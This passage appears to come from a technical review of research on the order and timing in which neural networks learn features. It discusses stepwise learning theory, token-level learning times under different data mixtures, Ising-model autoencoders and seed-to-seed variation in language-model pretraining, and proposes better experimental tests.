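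They compared the predicted step times and eigenvalue curves with those of a linear model trained on 500 pairs of small photographs. The signal strengths in this comparison come from the data rather than from the observed learning times. However, the equations describe exactly this kind of model, so the comparison mainly checks the mathematics, including the claim that small random weights soon behave like aligned ones.

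Simon and colleagues tested the theory on a harder case, deep networks, by training ResNets, which are image networks with skip connections, using three popular self-supervised losses. The embeddings gained one dimension at a time, most clearly when the starting weights were small, and the researchers describe the agreement with their theory as good but qualitative. This supports the prediction that networks learn the dimensions separately. But we can't tell which pattern was learned at each step from a rising count of dimensions, or from a rising count of effective units. For very wide networks, the theory also gives the signal strengths in terms of the tangent kernel. One could calculate these strengths for a ResNet before training and check whether it learns the patterns in the predicted order.

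The predicted order can also depend on how much a network's features change during training. For example, small and lazy networks learn the two modes in opposite orders. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) varies how much features change, and the public code for its figures could be a starting point for scoring the order at each setting.

### The same examples under two data mixtures

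Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens instead of averaging over them. A token's loss typically stays high, falls over a fairly short period, then levels off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the curve's midpoint as the learning time. Many such drops at different times add up to the smooth loss curve seen in language models.

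Their best measurement of order comes from an artificial task. They trained two small transformers for 400,000 steps to calculate expressions of lengths 1 to 10, such as sums and products modulo 23. One network's training data contained all lengths equally often. In the other's, the share of each length $L$ was proportional to $1/L^2$, so length 1 made up about 65% of the data and length 10 about 0.6%.

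Wang and colleagues tested both networks on the same 10,000 expressions, and both learned 5,955 of them within the recorded period. For each of these, the researchers counted how many of the others each network had learned earlier. The counts from the two runs had a correlation of 0.87, but they agreed less closely for expressions learned later. The researchers conclude that the order is stable globally but variable locally.

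These counts are ranks, so 0.87 is effectively a rank correlation. If the learning times, suitably rescaled, followed a bell-shaped joint distribution, about 16% of pairs would be in opposite orders in the two runs.

A correlation this high doesn't require much agreement in the order of individual examples. If the expressions fell into three equal groups, easy, medium and hard, and both networks learned the groups in that order, the correlation would be 0.89 even if the order within each group were random. With ten groups, it would be 0.99. The correlation among expressions of the same length would therefore be useful to know, because it would exclude the obvious differences in difficulty.

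The selection of examples could also hide disagreement, because the 5,955 expressions exclude any that only one of the two networks learned.

Since the two runs used different data mixtures, their correlation of 0.87 doesn't measure how well the order repeats across seeds. Two runs on each mixture would help separate the effect of the mixture from ordinary variation between runs. If runs on the same mixture also had a correlation of about 0.87, ordinary variation could explain most of the disagreement. If their correlation were 0.99, most of the disagreement would come from the mixture.

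In the experiment, shorter expressions came first even when all lengths were equally common, so frequency alone can't explain the order. Short expressions might come first because their signal is stronger or because the network needs them to learn longer ones. The second mixture doesn't separate these possibilities, since making short expressions more common favours the same order. Making long expressions the most common would be more informative. If they still came last by a wide margin, that would suggest that something other than frequency delays them, and the removal test could then show whether the cause is a missing prerequisite.

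Wang and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, networks learned rarer tokens later on average. They also plotted the loss for a few representative tokens in three runs with different seeds. Each token's loss fell at a similar time in all three runs, though these examples are too few to measure how repeatable the timing is.

### Varying the starting weights and the data order separately

In the theories, the starting weights and the data order affect training differently. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* varies them independently in 972 runs, pairing each of two model seeds with each of two data seeds for 243 combinations of network size, learning rate and batch size.

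An autoencoder has to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. In this study, the inputs were 16×16 grids from the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which neighbouring points tend to have the same value. A grid's magnetization is its average value, and its energy depends on how often neighbours differ. The study measured both in the networks' outputs, so the stages didn't have to be inferred from the loss.

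Networks that trained successfully learned magnetization first and energy later. Linear theory would suggest a similar order, because neighbouring points tend to match, which makes the whole-grid average the strongest pattern in the data. But a preference for simple solutions also favours magnetization, since it needs only one number per grid. The linear theory also doesn't strictly apply, because the networks were nonlinear and trained with Adam from ordinary-sized weights. The result agrees with several explanations but doesn't test any of them. A sharper test would be to calculate the strengths of the finer patterns in advance and compare them with when those patterns appear.

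The differences between runs are more informative about timing. The losses varied little between runs on the plateaus and much more during the drops. We would expect this if the runs passed through the same stages at different times. For example, a network has an error of 0.25 if it gives the same answer for every grid, and 0.1 if it reproduces each grid's average. When half the runs have dropped from the first error to the second, the standard deviation across runs is 0.075. Before any run has dropped and after all of them have, it is close to zero.

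The study's estimate of this variation combines 12 runs for each network size and learning rate, with four pairs of seeds at each of three batch sizes. Some of the variation may therefore come from the batch size. The estimate also doesn't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order. The same runs could be used to compare these two effects, but only roughly, since there are just two seeds for each.

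The same experiments show why we need a clear rule for when a feature counts as learned. In shallower networks, the error in the large-scale averages often fell to a minimum and then rose as the networks learned finer details. Such a network may first learn magnetization accurately well before the point after which it stays accurate.

The deepest networks, with 16 layers in each half, often got stuck. At the middle learning rate, only some runs reached the lower plateau, and at different times. A run that never reaches the second stage has no complete order to compare. If we leave such runs out, we may overestimate how often the order repeats, so we should report how many there were.

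Failed runs occur in language models too. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied PolyPythia, a set of small language models trained repeatedly with different seeds. They estimated which training texts moved each model's weights closest to their final values at different points in training. They compared three 160-million-parameter runs that differed only in their starting weights and three that differed only in data order. The broad pattern was similar across these runs, with slightly more variation when the data order changed. One 410-million-parameter run had sudden jumps in its loss and failed to learn properly, and its pattern was clearly different.

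This is evidence that something about training repeats, but it doesn't test stage order, because a text can move the weights toward their final values without teaching the model an identifiable skill. The results also depend on the chosen endpoint. For a larger model, measuring progress toward the weights at step 30,000 instead of step 143,000 tended to reverse the ranking of the texts, with an average rank correlation of $-0.55$.

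The pattern also changed with model size. As training went on, science and technology texts became more common among the least helpful texts for the smaller models, but less common for the larger ones. All the models trained on the same collection of text, so the data alone doesn't necessarily determine a pattern that repeats across seeds. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through similar phases more slowly.

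The common phases in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* have a similar limitation. They come from 14 statistics of the weights, and the study used three seeds only for its two smallest model sizes.

### Changing the data to test the cause

We can test a theory that names the cause of the order by changing that cause and checking whether training changes as predicted. Wang and colleagues came close to this in their arithmetic task. They used one run's learning times to divide the later training examples into 100 bands. They then resumed training from three points and moved 10 percentage points of the data into one band at a time.

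The most useful bands were those that the network would have learned next anyway, which were bands 25 to 30 when training resumed at step 100,000, 50 to 60 at step 200,000, and 70 to 90 at step 300,000. In a further experiment, adding examples that the network was due to learn soon made it reach a target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times faster from these three points. The individual drops in loss were about as steep as before but came earlier. The mixture of data can therefore change when a network learns something, even if the model and optimizer stay the same.

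A simple race between independent features could explain why the later bands didn't help, even if the network wasn't missing any prerequisites for them. Suppose two features have reached sizes of 0.05 and 0.0001, and extra data raises each one's growth rate from 1 to 1.2 for two units of time. The first feature reaches 0.55 instead of 0.37, which would visibly lower the loss, while the second reaches 0.0011 instead of 0.0007, which is too small a change to show in the loss.

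We could tell these explanations apart by returning to the original mixture and continuing to train. If the features are in a race, the second feature keeps its advantage and escapes about 0.4 units of time earlier. If the second feature can't grow until the network has learned a prerequisite, the extra data should have almost no lasting effect.

Some experiments on smaller networks have tested a proposed cause more directly. Rawal and DeWeese's experiment with rotated features and Zhang and colleagues' comparison of digit pairs both support signal strength as a cause of stage timing. The earlier target $0.1x_1+0.3x_2x_3x_4$ would be a good test of stage order, because the leap conjecture and the short Bayesian formula predict opposite orders for it. We could train networks with many seeds and measure both terms in their outputs to see which is learned first.
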